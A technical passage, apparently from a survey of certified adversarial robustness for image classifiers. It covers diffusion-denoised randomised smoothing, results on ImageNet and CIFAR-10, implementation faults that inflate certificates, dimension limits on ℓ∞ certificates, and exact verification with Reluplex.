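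Better denoisers came from image generation. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise, and it is trained on pictures mixed with Gaussian noise of many strengths. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined a publicly available diffusion model with a publicly available classifier and trained neither. They only had to rescale the smoothed inputs to match the diffusion model's training inputs. Smoothing produces x + σZ, where Z is standard Gaussian noise, while the diffusion model is trained on √a·x + √(1 − a)·Z, where a smaller a means more noise. Multiplying the noisy input by √a gives this form if (1 − a)/a = σ². On the model's pixel scale, σ = 0.5 corresponds to a = 0.8.

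A diffusion model normally removes noise in hundreds of small steps and adds a little fresh noise after each. Carlini and colleagues used a single step. The single step gives a blurrier picture, but the many small steps invent sharp details that were not in the original, and these can turn it into a picture of something else. (They later found that a multi-step method without fresh noise did better than the single step.)

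Carlini and colleagues trained several models on CIFAR-10 to find out why a diffusion model did so much better than the denoisers of 2020. Learning to remove many strengths of noise made a model better at removing noise at σ = 0.5. An ordinary classifier recognised 72.3% of the pictures cleaned by a model trained on the full range of noise levels, compared with 60.1% of those cleaned by a model trained on σ = 0.5 alone.

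The classifier's extra training data also helped, but less after brief further training on denoised images. At radius 0.5, the method certified 55.7% of images with a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 and 63.0% with one trained on a much larger collection. After the further training, the figures were 63.8% and 65.5%.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, studied the denoiser's errors. If the true noise is Z and the denoiser estimates it as Ẑ, the cleaned picture is x + σ(Z − Ẑ), so any error in the estimate stays in the picture, multiplied by σ. They start from a random draw of noise, move it a short way in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, and train the classifier on the cleaned result, so that it learns from denoising errors that are more harmful than average.

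### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent. The figures for the two middle methods come from Carlini and colleagues' comparison, and a dash means that the comparison has no figure for that radius. Ordinary accuracy is measured on the smoothed classifier used for radius 0.5.

| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
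|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with noise, 2019 (Cohen and colleagues) | 67 | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 |
| Adversarial training, 2019 (Salman, Yang and colleagues) | 65 | 56 | – | 27 | 20 |
| Custom denoiser, 2020 (*Denoised Smoothing*) | 60 | 33 | 14 | – | – |
| Diffusion denoiser, 2022 (Carlini and colleagues) | 82.8 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Diffusion denoiser and worst-case noise, 2025 (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 79 | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 |

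Certified accuracy rose from 49% in 2019 to 74% in 2025 at radius 0.5, and from 37% to 64% at radius 1.0. Hedayatnia and colleagues describe their 2025 results as the state of the art, but they tested only 100 ImageNet images. The standard error of the 74% is more than four percentage points, so their lead over the 71.1% that Carlini and colleagues measured on 1,000 images could be due to chance. A fairer comparison is with the same method trained on ordinary random noise and tested on the same 100 images. The new training certified 74 images at radius 0.5 and 64 at radius 1.0, compared with 68 and 59 for ordinary noise.

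Their ImageNet comparison also includes only versions of Carlini and colleagues' method, so it leaves out DensePure, which denoises each noisy copy several times, in many random steps each time, and takes a vote among the results. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tested this kind of vote on ImageNet and found that going from one run per copy to five raised certified accuracy but lowered ordinary accuracy. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. If a single run is right 70% of the time, a majority of five is right 84% of the time, which increases the radius. But if a single run is right only 40% of the time and there are two classes, the majority is right just 32% of the time.

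No single classifier achieves all the results in a row of the table, because researchers choose the best noise level for each radius. Carlini and colleagues' 71.1% at radius 0.5 comes from a classifier with σ = 0.25, which cannot certify any image at radius 1.0 because its largest possible radius with 10,000 votes is 0.80. Their classifier with σ = 0.5 certifies 67.8% of images at radius 0.5 and 54.3% at 1.0, but its ordinary accuracy is 77.1%.

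The number of votes also helps to explain the weak result at radius 3.0. With σ = 1, this radius requires a lower bound on pA of 0.99865. At most three of 10,000 votes may disagree, compared with about a hundred of 100,000. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the result is also weak because the diffusion model fills in very noisy pictures with features of the wrong class. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 29% at this radius, also with 10,000 votes, so a better base classifier can make up much of the loss.

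On CIFAR-10, training with noise gave a certified accuracy of 43% at radius 0.5 and 22% at radius 1.0 in 2019. Carlini and colleagues reached 65.5% at 0.5 after training the classifier further. Hedayatnia and colleagues used a much smaller classifier and reached 62.8% at 0.5 and 46.6% at 1.0, measured on 500 images.

All these radii are still small compared with the ℓ2 length of an attack like the one on the moon-landing photograph, which can reach about 12.

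### Fewer votes, or a weaker guarantee

Certification is slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds for each ImageNet image on a graphics card of the time, compared with 0.15 seconds for a prediction from 100 votes. Carlini and colleagues' pipeline processes 825 CIFAR-10 images per second on a data-centre processor, so 100,000 noisy copies of one small picture take two minutes. (Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound need only one pass per input, but they certify fewer ImageNet images.)

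The obvious way to reduce computation is to take fewer votes, which keeps the full guarantee but shrinks the radius, as the earlier table of votes shows. Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023), in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, describe a refinement that varies the number of votes from input to input and slightly reduces the average radius. They also warn against compressing the base classifier to make it faster. A compressed network is a different base classifier, so the original's certificates do not apply to it.

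Another way to save votes is to stop as soon as the result is clear. The Clopper–Pearson bound does not allow this, because it assumes the number of votes was fixed in advance. Václav Voráček (2024) replaced it with a confidence sequence, a bound that gives the same guarantee but remains valid whenever sampling stops. In Lin and colleagues' measurements, this cut the time per image from 9.8 seconds to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 seconds to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet, with almost no change in certified accuracy.

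Lin and colleagues' method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, runs the network once on the clean input instead of on many noisy copies. It treats all layers but the last as a linear function near that input, so Gaussian noise in the input becomes Gaussian noise in the class scores. Another approximation, the Laplace bridge, converts this into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. The method draws 100,000 lists from it, counts how often class A has the highest probability, and uses the Clopper–Pearson bound and the usual formula to turn that count into a radius. This takes 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, and on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, it was up to 494 times faster than ordinary smoothing.

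Lin and colleagues' argument does not establish their claim that the method preserves the formal guarantee. The theorem requires a lower bound that is valid for the votes of the base classifier, but theirs is valid only for the Dirichlet distribution. They prove that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the one it replaces when the noise in the scores is small, but they do not adjust the radius for the remaining difference or for the error of treating the network as linear. That error could be large, because a linear approximation is reliable only for small changes, and with σ = 0.5 the noise in a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28.

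The Laplace-Bridged Smoothing paper compares its method with direct sampling on CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise. At σ = 0.5, direct sampling with 100,000 votes certified 0.8% of images at radius 0.5, while Laplace-Bridged Smoothing reported 81.1%. That radius requires pA to be at least 0.84. Direct sampling estimates pA very accurately with that many votes, so for most images the method's supposed lower bound must be above the true pA. The smoothing proof does not cover the method's own answers either. The proof applies to averages of one fixed function over shifted noise, but this method builds a new approximation at every input, so its radii are estimates without a guarantee.

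In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) explicitly accept a weaker guarantee. Their proxy certificate approves an input if the network's score on a single noisy copy exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they run the full smoothing certificate on a calibration set of a few hundred unlabelled images. Only images that fail the full certificate can be falsely approved, so they choose the lowest threshold that lets few enough of them through.

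The threshold also has to allow for attacks, since an attacker can push an input's score up. The chance of approval is an average over Gaussian noise, so the smoothing theorem limits how much an attack of a given size can raise it. To keep false approvals below 5% under attacks of size 0.14 with σ = 0.5, the rate on clean images must be at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.14/0.5), or 2.7%. The limit soon becomes impractical for larger attacks. At size 0.75 it is 0.08%, and because the calibration rule always counts one extra false approval as a precaution, a calibration set needs at least about 1,200 images to meet it. The experiments used at most 500, and the standard method has no result at that size of attack.

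The remaining guarantee is that, on average over future inputs and the choice of calibration images, at most 5% of inputs will be ones that the proxy approves even though an attack has changed the answer. This requires the clean inputs to come from the same source as the calibration images, and it guarantees nothing for a particular input or class of inputs. The 5% is a share of all inputs, so if the proxy approves 56% of them, as it did on ImageNet at radius 0.14, about 9% of its approvals could be false.

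In that experiment, the number of network passes per image fell from 2,000 to 51, 50 of which were used to choose the answer. The share of images with a certificate, whether or not the answer was right, fell from 70.06% to 56.11%, and at radius 0.5 it fell from 54.65% to 29.01%. Running the full certificate whenever the proxy failed to certify an image raised the share at radius 0.14 to 72.35%, with an average of 829 passes per image, but the guarantee for the whole procedure still holds only on average.

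### How a correct theorem can produce a false certificate

The proof assumes real numbers, true Gaussian noise and a count of all the votes. An implementation that violates any of these assumptions can report a radius that is too large.

Computers store numbers to a limited precision, and this can destroy the overlap between noise clouds that every smoothing proof depends on. If a computer stored inputs to three decimal places but generated noise to only two, every noisy copy of 0.500 would end in 0 and every noisy copy of 0.501 would end in 1. A base classifier that reads the last digit could then answer "cat" for all copies of the first input and "dog" for all copies of the second. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 votes, the algorithm would certify a radius of 1.91 around 0.500, although the answer changes at a distance of 0.001. Real floating-point arithmetic is much finer, and nothing in ordinary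 training teaches a network to read the last digits. But the guarantee is meant to hold for every base classifier, including one built to obtain false certificates, and with rounded numbers it does not. Voráček and Hein addressed the problem in *Sound randomized smoothing in floating-point arithmetic* (2023).

Poor random numbers cause similar errors. The radius is proportional to σ, so if a faulty generator produces noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 where the formula uses 0.5, the reported radius is 25% too large for the same votes. Repeated noise is harder to notice. If the generator restarts after every 1,000 noisy copies, 100,000 unanimous votes contain only 1,000 independent ones, and the algorithm reports a radius of 3.81σ when it should report 2.46σ. The noise used for predictions must also be unpredictable. Zargarbashi and colleagues assume that every query uses fresh noise unknown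 to the attacker, because an attacker who knew the noise in advance could design a change to fool those particular copies.

A third fault comes from discarding the noisy copies on which the base classifier is unsure and counting only its confident answers. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that this can invalidate the certificate. Suppose a system discards nine out of ten noisy copies and the base classifier labels 90% of the rest A. A's share of the retained votes is 0.9, but the probability that a noisy copy is both retained and labelled A is only 0.09. The smoothing theorem limits how fast this probability can change as the input moves. It does not limit how fast A's share can change, because the proportion of retained copies also changes.

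Their counterexample is one-dimensional, with noise of σ = 1. The base classifier answers "cat" below −1 and "dog" above 1, and the system discards every noisy copy in between because the classifier isn't confident there. By symmetry, the two classes are tied at x = 0, so the answer changes there.

The point x = −0.1 is 0.10 away from the boundary. A noisy copy falls below −1 with probability Φ(−0.9) = 0.184 and above 1 with probability Φ(−1.1) = 0.136, so the share of "cat" among the retained votes is 0.184/(0.184 + 0.136) = 0.576. The usual formula then gives a radius of Φ⁻¹(0.576) = 0.19. But the answer is "dog" at x = 0.01, which is only 0.11 away and therefore inside that radius.

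The repair keeps the discarded copies in the denominator. With the probabilities 0.184 for "cat" and 0.136 for "dog", the theorem's formula for two classes and a remainder gives

R = ½ · (Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136)) = ½ · (−0.9 + 1.1) = 0.10,

which is the exact distance to the boundary. The classifier stays the same, since dividing both probabilities by the same number does not change which is larger. Neither class reaches one half here, so the algorithm cannot simply give the rival everything that the leader leaves over. Khilji and colleagues compute a lower bound for the leader and two upper bounds for the strongest rival, one from the rivals' own counts and one from the votes that are neither for the leader nor discarded. They use the smaller upper bound and divide the failure probability among the three. The repair needs no additional runs of the network.

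The ordinary formula remains valid for the retained votes if the retained region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The region in the counterexample is not convex, because it has a gap in the middle. For filters in general, the winning class's share of the retained votes is not enough to certify any radius. Unless that share is 100%, Khilji and colleagues can construct a filter that gives the same share but puts the boundary as close to the input as they like.

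Khilji and colleagues found the same fault in the released code of AuditVotes, a smoothing method by Lai and colleagues (2026). Its image version keeps only votes with a confidence above 0.9 and computes the radius from the vote share among those kept. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, this calculation gave a certified accuracy of 60.07% at radius 0.5. The repaired calculation gave 32.02% for the same classifier, and smoothing without a filter gave 39.17%. The filter therefore reduced certified accuracy by about 7 percentage points, whereas the faulty calculation had shown a gain of about 21. Khilji and colleagues also searched for actual failures around 128 images chosen without looking at the model's output. For 12 of them, they found a point inside the reported radius where the filtered classifier gave a different answer, and confirmed it with fresh samples.

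## Why does smoothing fail for some kinds of change?

Randomised smoothing gives weak guarantees against attacks that change every coordinate a little, which is what an ℓ∞ limit allows. If an attacker shifts each of d coordinates by ε, the change has ℓ2 length ε√d, so an ℓ2 certificate of radius r guarantees only r/√d per coordinate. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528 and √d is about 388. If intensities run from 0 to 255 and are scaled to between 0 and 1, a radius of 1.0 therefore covers a shift of only 0.66 of a level in every value. It covers a shift of one full level in at most about 65,000 values.

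To cover a change of up to 8 levels in every pixel value, the certified ℓ2 radius must be 12.2 for such an image, but only 1.74 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the certified radius is at most 3.81σ. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, σ must therefore be at least 3.2 for the larger image and 0.46 for the CIFAR-10 image.

### Can a different noise distribution help?

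When Cohen and colleagues proved the Gaussian theorem, they suspected that other kinds of noise might give similar guarantees for general ℓp distances. This was true for ℓ1, but later papers proved that for every p above 2, including ℓ∞, the certified radius must shrink as d grows unless the noise grows too.

The simplest case is noise drawn independently, from the same distribution, for each coordinate. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that for a broad class of such noise the largest certifiable ℓp radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), which is 1/√d for ℓ∞. A base classifier that uses only the average brightness of the image shows why. An attack that raises every value by ε raises the average by ε, while averaging d independent noise values reduces their standard deviation from σ to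 σ/√d. With σ = 0.5 and d = 150,528, the averaged noise has a standard deviation of about a third of an intensity level, so a one-level shift is easy to detect.

For large d, the averaged noise is approximately Gaussian whatever the distribution of the individual values, as long as their variance is finite. A classifier that thresholds average brightness then loses its majority at a perturbation of about ε = σΦ⁻¹(pA)/√d. Gaussian noise already certifies this ℓ∞ radius, so no other independent noise with the same variance can do noticeably better in high dimensions.

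Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, dropped the assumption of independence. Their theorem covers any noise distribution, as long as it is the same at every input and the guarantee holds for all base classifiers. Let s be the lead, as a share of the vote, above which the scheme promises an ℓ∞ radius of ε. Then the average variance of the noise per coordinate is at least

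(ε²d/800) · (1 − s)/s².

The proof starts from the overlap between the noise distributions around the original input and the attacked one. The guarantee requires that no allowed attack change the probability of any region by more than a limit s, because otherwise one could build a base classifier that violates the guarantee.

In one dimension this forces the noise to spread out. If we divide the line into intervals of length ε, a shift by ε moves each interval onto the next. Blum and colleagues show that the probabilities of any two intervals can then differ by at most s. Intervals far from the centre have probabilities close to zero, so no interval can have a probability greater than s. With s = 0.1, the noise must cover at least ten intervals.

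An attacker can shift each of the d coordinates up or down by ε, which moves the input a distance of ε√d. The noise must be correspondingly wide in the direction of each such shift, and many of these directions are perpendicular to one another. In four dimensions, for example, the sign patterns (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) are all perpendicular. Blum and colleagues find at least d/2 perpendicular patterns in any dimension and add up the required widths with Pythagoras's theorem. They then remove the noisiest coordinate and repeat the argument, which shows that 99% of the coordinates need a variance that grows in proportion to d.

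The constant in this bound is very loose. For 8 levels, 150,528 values and a lead of 0.5, the bound gives a minimum standard deviation of only 0.61, while Gaussian noise with two classes would need 18. The bound is still useful because it grows with d at the same rate as the Gaussian requirement, so certifying an ℓ2 radius and dividing by √d is close to the best that any fixed noise can do.

Large noise can still be useful, so Yang and colleagues added a condition on accuracy. They also allowed the noise to differ from input to input. They call a scheme useful if it meets two requirements. First, for every base classifier, a vote clearly above one half must stay above one half within a radius ε. Second, for any two inputs at least a distance of 1 apart, some base classifier's votes on them must differ by a fixed amount. They proved that a useful scheme's ℓ∞ radius is at most a constant times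 1/√d, and that its ℓ1 or ℓ2 radius cannot grow with d.

One proof of smoothing's limits in ℓ∞ treats smoothing as a map from inputs to noise clouds that must keep close inputs close and distant inputs apart. In ℓ∞, changing d coordinates by 1 each, up or down, is a change of size 1, the same as changing one coordinate by 1. But if each of these changes detectably shifts the noise cloud, changing all d with random signs typically shifts it at least on the order of √d times as far as changing one. The map therefore has to distort distances by a factor of about √d, and the certified radius shrinks by that factor.

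For ℓ∞, the accuracy condition is quite demanding, although Yang and colleagues describe it as very mild. Two images are at an ℓ∞ distance of 1 if a single value differs by the full range, so the condition requires the noise to leave that value readable. An image classifier can work without meeting this condition, because most pictures of cats differ from pictures of dogs in thousands of pixels. The theorem doesn't rule out a smoothing scheme that obscures individual pixels but preserves larger shapes.

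Changing the shape of the noise gains little for ℓ∞. Yang and colleagues worked out which shape gives the largest certified radius when the leading class has only just over half of the vote. The best shape is a cube for ℓ1 and a ball for ℓ2. For ℓ∞ it is a rhombus in two dimensions and a twelve-sided solid in three, and in high dimensions it is so complicated that it is hard to sample from. A ball approximates it to within a constant factor, and in their CIFAR-10 experiments ball-shaped noise certified more at ℓ∞ than cubes or diamonds.

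Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, extended the limits to ℓ2 for all continuous noise that is symmetric about the origin. In their proof, the worst-case base classifier assigns class A to part of a ball with a flat face, and the attack moves the noise at right angles to that face until A loses its majority. The resulting bound is

r < (5/√d) · ℓ(pA),

where ℓ(pA) is the length below which a share pA of the noise vectors fall (apart from a tiny correction). For Gaussian noise this length is close to σ√d, so the bound is about 5σ in every dimension. The ℓ2 radius shrinks with d only if the total length of the noise stays fixed, which means less noise per pixel in larger images.

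The bound also implies that, in an image with 150,528 values, Gaussian noise must be about 78 times as long as the radius it certifies. To certify a radius of 12.2, which covers changes of up to 8 levels in every value, the noise must have a length of at least 944. The distance between an all-black image and an all-white one is only 388.

### Do larger images tolerate more noise?

Cohen and colleagues' answer to the dimension problem was that a high-resolution image can take more noise before it becomes unrecognisable, so σ can grow with resolution. Suppose we enlarge a picture by replacing each pixel with a block of 7 by 7 identical pixels. Averaging over each block reduces the noise by a factor of 7, so a classifier can tolerate seven times as much noise and get a certified radius seven times as large. √d also grows by a factor of 7, so the guarantee per pixel stays the same. None of the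 theorems contradicts this. Those about fixed noise require σ to grow like √d, and in this example it can.

However, real photographs are not made of repeated pixels. Kumar and colleagues found that the argument held for CIFAR-10 pictures rescaled to different sizes, but not when they compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet. The table uses figures from *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) to show the size of the shortfall. It gives certified accuracy for networks trained with noise and the number of levels per pixel that each ℓ2 radius guarantees.

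| ℓ2 radius | Levels, CIFAR-10 | Certified accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Levels, ImageNet | Certified accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 41.3% | 0.33 | 47.0% |
| 1.0 | 4.6 | 18.9% | 0.66 | 33.2% |
| 1.5 | 6.9 | 10.2% | 0.99 | 21.4% |
| 2.0 | 9.2 | 4.1% | 1.31 | 13.7% |
| 3.0 | 13.8 | 0.1% | 1.97 | 3.6% |

Certified radii are larger for larger images, but not by enough to keep the guarantee per pixel constant. Certified accuracy falls to 10.2% at a radius of 2.25 on ImageNet, compared with 1.5 on CIFAR-10. That is a factor of 1.5, while a constant guarantee per pixel would require a factor of 7. In the 2025 results of Hedayatnia and colleagues, the ImageNet radius is also less than twice the CIFAR-10 radius at the same certified accuracy of 46.6%. The comparison is not quite a fair test of the effect of image size, because ImageNet also has a hundred times as many classes. Still,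 the harder task needs the detail in the extra pixels, and heavier noise destroys it.

Smoothing is unsuitable for certifying large images against ℓ∞ changes of 8 levels per pixel. Bound propagation, which tracks the range of possible values through the network, suits ℓ∞ changes better.

### What more could a certificate use?

The limits above apply to certificates that use only the vote shares at the input. Knowing anything more about the base classifier rules out some of the worst cases that these certificates must allow for.

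One such fact is how steeply the vote changes at x. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) and *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) use this slope without altering the smoothed classifier. In the earlier one-dimensional example with σ = 1, a 54% vote for "cat" at x = 0 certified a radius of only 0.10. The slope of the vote at 0 is zero by symmetry, which rules out the worst-case half-space because its slope would be 0.40. Among classifiers with a 54% vote and zero slope, the worst one returns "cat" between −0.74 and 0.74, and its vote falls to one half at a distance of 0.43. The certified radius is therefore about four times as large, although the true radius is still unlimited.

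For an image, the slope has one component per pixel value, and estimating it reliably takes a great many noisy copies. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that the improvement in practice is fairly marginal. Another method gathers many more statistics about the base classifier, but Yang and colleagues report that it takes about 100 times as long to run as an ordinary certificate.

Li, Zhang and colleagues instead count votes under a second noise distribution. On ImageNet, this distribution keeps only the noise vectors from the first that are shorter than a set length. The boundary of the worst-case half-space is only 1.28σ from x for a 90% vote, so some of these short vectors cross it too. If the base classifier returns A for all the short vectors, that half-space can no longer be the worst case.

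They also change the main noise. Ordinary Gaussian noise vectors in high dimensions all have nearly the same length, so a length cutoff picks out few that are clearly shorter. Their generalised Gaussian has the same average squared length, but its vectors vary much more in length. With this noise, they prove that the certified ℓ2 radius is at least 0.02σ√d for large enough d. Dividing by √d gives an ℓ∞ radius of at least 0.02σ, which does not shrink with the dimension.

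The theorem assumes that the base classifier is correct on essentially every copy whose noise is no longer than some limit, which in the main example is the median length of Gaussian noise. For an ImageNet picture with σ = 0.5, that length is 194, half the distance between an all-black image and an all-white one. Taken literally, the assumption means that the base classifier has almost no adversarial examples within that distance. But many photographs of other things are that close, and an accurate classifier has to label them differently. These exceptions fill so little of the space that sampling never finds them, but sampling can't prove that there are none. Once the calculation allows for sampling error, the growth with √d soon stops.

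The remaining gain is moderate. With the same total of 100,000 votes, half from each distribution, certified accuracy at radius 2.0 rose from 13.7% to 18.7% on ImageNet and from 4.1% to 6.4% on CIFAR-10. All four figures are for the generalised Gaussian. Li, Zhang and colleagues report that ordinary Gaussian noise did equally well or slightly better when combined with the strongest training methods and the ordinary proof. Hedayatnia and colleagues later used the ordinary proof to reach 40% certified accuracy on ImageNet at the same radius.

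Further changes to the noise have had mixed results. Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, derived the radius for a family of noise distributions that vary the exponent of the Gaussian. Their formula converges to the ordinary one as the dimension increases.

In *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) compare the usual certificate with a perfect one, which uses complete knowledge of the base classifier, to find how much a certificate could gain in principle. Their test case has uniform noise over a ball and a cone-shaped class boundary. An attack shifts the ball, and the usual certificate can use only the overlap between the original and shifted balls. It must assume the worst about everything outside that overlap. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional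 ball lies near its surface, so even a small shift leaves little overlap. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a shift of one tenth of the radius leaves an overlap of about 0.6% of the ball's volume. For the sharpest cones, the usual certificate guarantees almost nothing in high dimensions, even when no attack of that size could succeed.

Real networks seem to have such points as well. If the usual certificate is the best possible at some input, the correct class must lose votes as the ball of noise grows. Ettedgui and colleagues enlarged the ball slightly for three CIFAR-10 networks, and the correct class gained votes at nearly half of the correctly classified images. A better certificate exists at those images, but the test doesn't measure how much better.

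Ettedgui and colleagues proved that votes under enough different noise distributions can bring the certificate as close to perfect as one likes. Only the certification uses the extra noise, so the smoothed classifier and its accuracy stay the same. The proof divides the space into small cubes and tests each one. Even splitting each coordinate in two would give about 10⁹²⁵ cubes for a CIFAR-10 image. Two distributions are enough if the decision boundary is known to be a cone with its tip at the input, but nobody has such knowledge about a deep network. Finding the worst-case classifier that matches several votes is also a hard optimisation problem. Ettedgui and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is now computation rather than an impossibility theorem. That distinction makes no difference in practice unless someone finds a shortcut, because the number of tests grows exponentially with the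 dimension.

### Does smoothing in fewer dimensions help?

If high dimension is the problem, an obvious remedy is to add the noise to a smaller version of the input. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, split the pixels of an image into two interleaved half-resolution images. Each half has its own base classifier and its own noise, and the smoothed classifier adds the two sets of votes. If A receives shares p₁ and p₂, the certified radius is

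R = (σ/√2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

To overturn the answer, an attacker has to perturb the two halves by lengths that add up to σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)). The halves share no pixels, so these lengths combine by Pythagoras's theorem, and the overall perturbation is smallest when they are equal. This gives the factor 1/√2.

With σ = 0.5 and 90% of the vote in both halves, the radius is 0.91, which is √2 times the radius of 0.64 for a single vote of 90%. Xia and colleagues say that their upper limit on the radius decreases at the slower rate of 1/√m + 1/√n, where m and n are the numbers of values in the two halves. But when m = n = d/2, this sum equals 2.83/√d, so the limit still decreases in proportion to 1/√d and the method improves only the constant.

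Each base classifier sees only half of the pixels, which can lower its vote share. Two votes of 82% give the same radius as a single vote of 90%, so splitting the image gives a larger radius than that single vote if both votes stay above 82%. They often do, because neighbouring pixels are so similar. Xia and colleagues report higher certified accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet when they combine the split with existing training methods.

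Projected smoothing, which Pfrommer and colleagues proposed in 2023, reduces the input to the few directions in which real data vary most and adds noise only there. The reduction removes changes at right angles to those directions, so they can be any size without affecting the prediction. The certified region becomes a ball extended without limit in all the discarded directions, with a far larger volume than an ordinary ball.

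A larger volume does not necessarily mean a larger radius. Adding Gaussian noise to the whole image and then reducing its dimension gives the same votes as reducing the dimension first and then adding noise, so the ordinary theorem already certifies the same ℓ2 radius. For ℓ∞, the crucial attack shifts all pixels equally. Photographs vary widely in overall brightness, so the reduction will normally keep that direction, and the guarantee per pixel is still r/√d.

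### When noise removes a class

The noise also changes the smoothed classifier's answers on inputs that nobody has attacked. In the one-dimensional example, the noise prevented the smoothed classifier from ever returning "dog".

High dimensions make this worse. Suppose a base classifier for CIFAR-10 assigns a class to all inputs within a distance ρ of a central picture. With σ = 0.5, the noise vectors are about 27.7 long. If ρ is 29, nearly all noisy copies of the central picture stay inside the region. If ρ is 27, only about 2% do, and the class disappears from the smoothed classifier. For an ImageNet picture with the same σ, ρ must exceed about 194 for most noisy copies to stay inside.

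Regions that are not enclosed can shrink as well. If a class occupies the corner where two coordinates are both positive, a point at the tip gets only a quarter of the votes. On the diagonal, the new boundary lies where each coordinate equals 0.54σ, so the smoothed classifier assigns points between there and the tip to a different class. Compact or pointed regions shrink while their neighbours grow, so a large loss of accuracy for one class may not show in the overall accuracy.

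Training on noisy images reduces the damage from smoothing, because the base classifier can learn to enlarge a class's region that would otherwise shrink. It can't help where the noise makes two classes look alike, because enlarging one class's region shrinks the other's.

### Why the noise level cannot simply follow the input

One noise level σ rarely suits all inputs. An image close to a class boundary needs light noise, while one far from any boundary could get a larger certified radius with heavy noise. Several methods therefore chose σ separately for each input and then applied the usual formula. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) showed that these certificates have no valid proof.

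The theorem compares two noise clouds of the same width σ, one around x and one around x + δ. If σ depends on the input, the clouds can differ in width, and in high dimensions even a small difference means they barely overlap. With σ = 0.5, the noise added to an ImageNet picture has a length of about 194.0, with a standard deviation of about 0.35. Raising σ by 1% increases the length to about 195.9, which is more than five standard deviations away.

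If a base classifier returns "cat" within a distance of 195 from x and "dog" beyond it, more than 99% of the votes at x go to "cat", and the usual formula certifies a radius above 1. But if σ is 1% larger at a neighbouring input, more than 99% of the votes there go to "dog", however close that input is to x.

A valid proof therefore has to limit how fast σ can change. Súkeník and colleagues show that the limit on the relative change in σ per unit of distance becomes stricter as the dimension grows. Input-dependent noise can be certified within that limit, but for large images σ must be nearly constant over the distances that matter, so there is little reason left to vary it.

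## Can the network itself be bounded, without adding noise?

A smoothing certificate uses only a network's outputs, but two other kinds of certificate use its weights. Bound propagation tracks the whole set of allowed inputs through the layers and computes a range that contains every score those inputs can produce. A 1-Lipschitz network consists of layers that never magnify a change in their input, so the margin between its top two scores converts directly into a certified radius.

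Both kinds of guarantee are deterministic, whereas a smoothing certificate usually has a 0.1% chance of being false. A 1-Lipschitz network also needs only one forward pass (a single run of the network) to certify an input. Smoothing needs thousands, which has confined most evaluations of it to at most 1,000 test images (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026, *LipNeXt*). Bound propagation also suits ℓ∞ changes, where smoothing is weak. If an attacker can shift every pixel value by up to ε, the allowed inputs form a box, which one range per pixel value describes exactly.

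### Exact verification

The most direct approach is to have a solver search the allowed inputs for one where a rival class scores at least as high as the winner. The solver receives the network, the input box and this condition on the scores as constraints. Any solution is an adversarial example, and if there is no solution, the prediction is certified.

The linear layers are easy to handle. The ReLU units are harder because each can be either active, passing on its input, or inactive, returning zero. If we fix the state of every unit, the network becomes linear and standard methods settle the question quickly, but n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states.

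Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, reduced the number of cases by splitting only when necessary. Their solver extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It temporarily allows a unit's input and output to violate the ReLU function, repairs these violations one at a time, and splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only if the repairs are not enough. They tested it on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLU units. Among other things, they proved that the networks always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

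With 300 units there are about 10⁹⁰ combinations, so trying them all would have been infeasible. Splitting on demand can still be slow in the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, note that Reluplex can take several hours to find the smallest adversarial change for one input to a network of this size.

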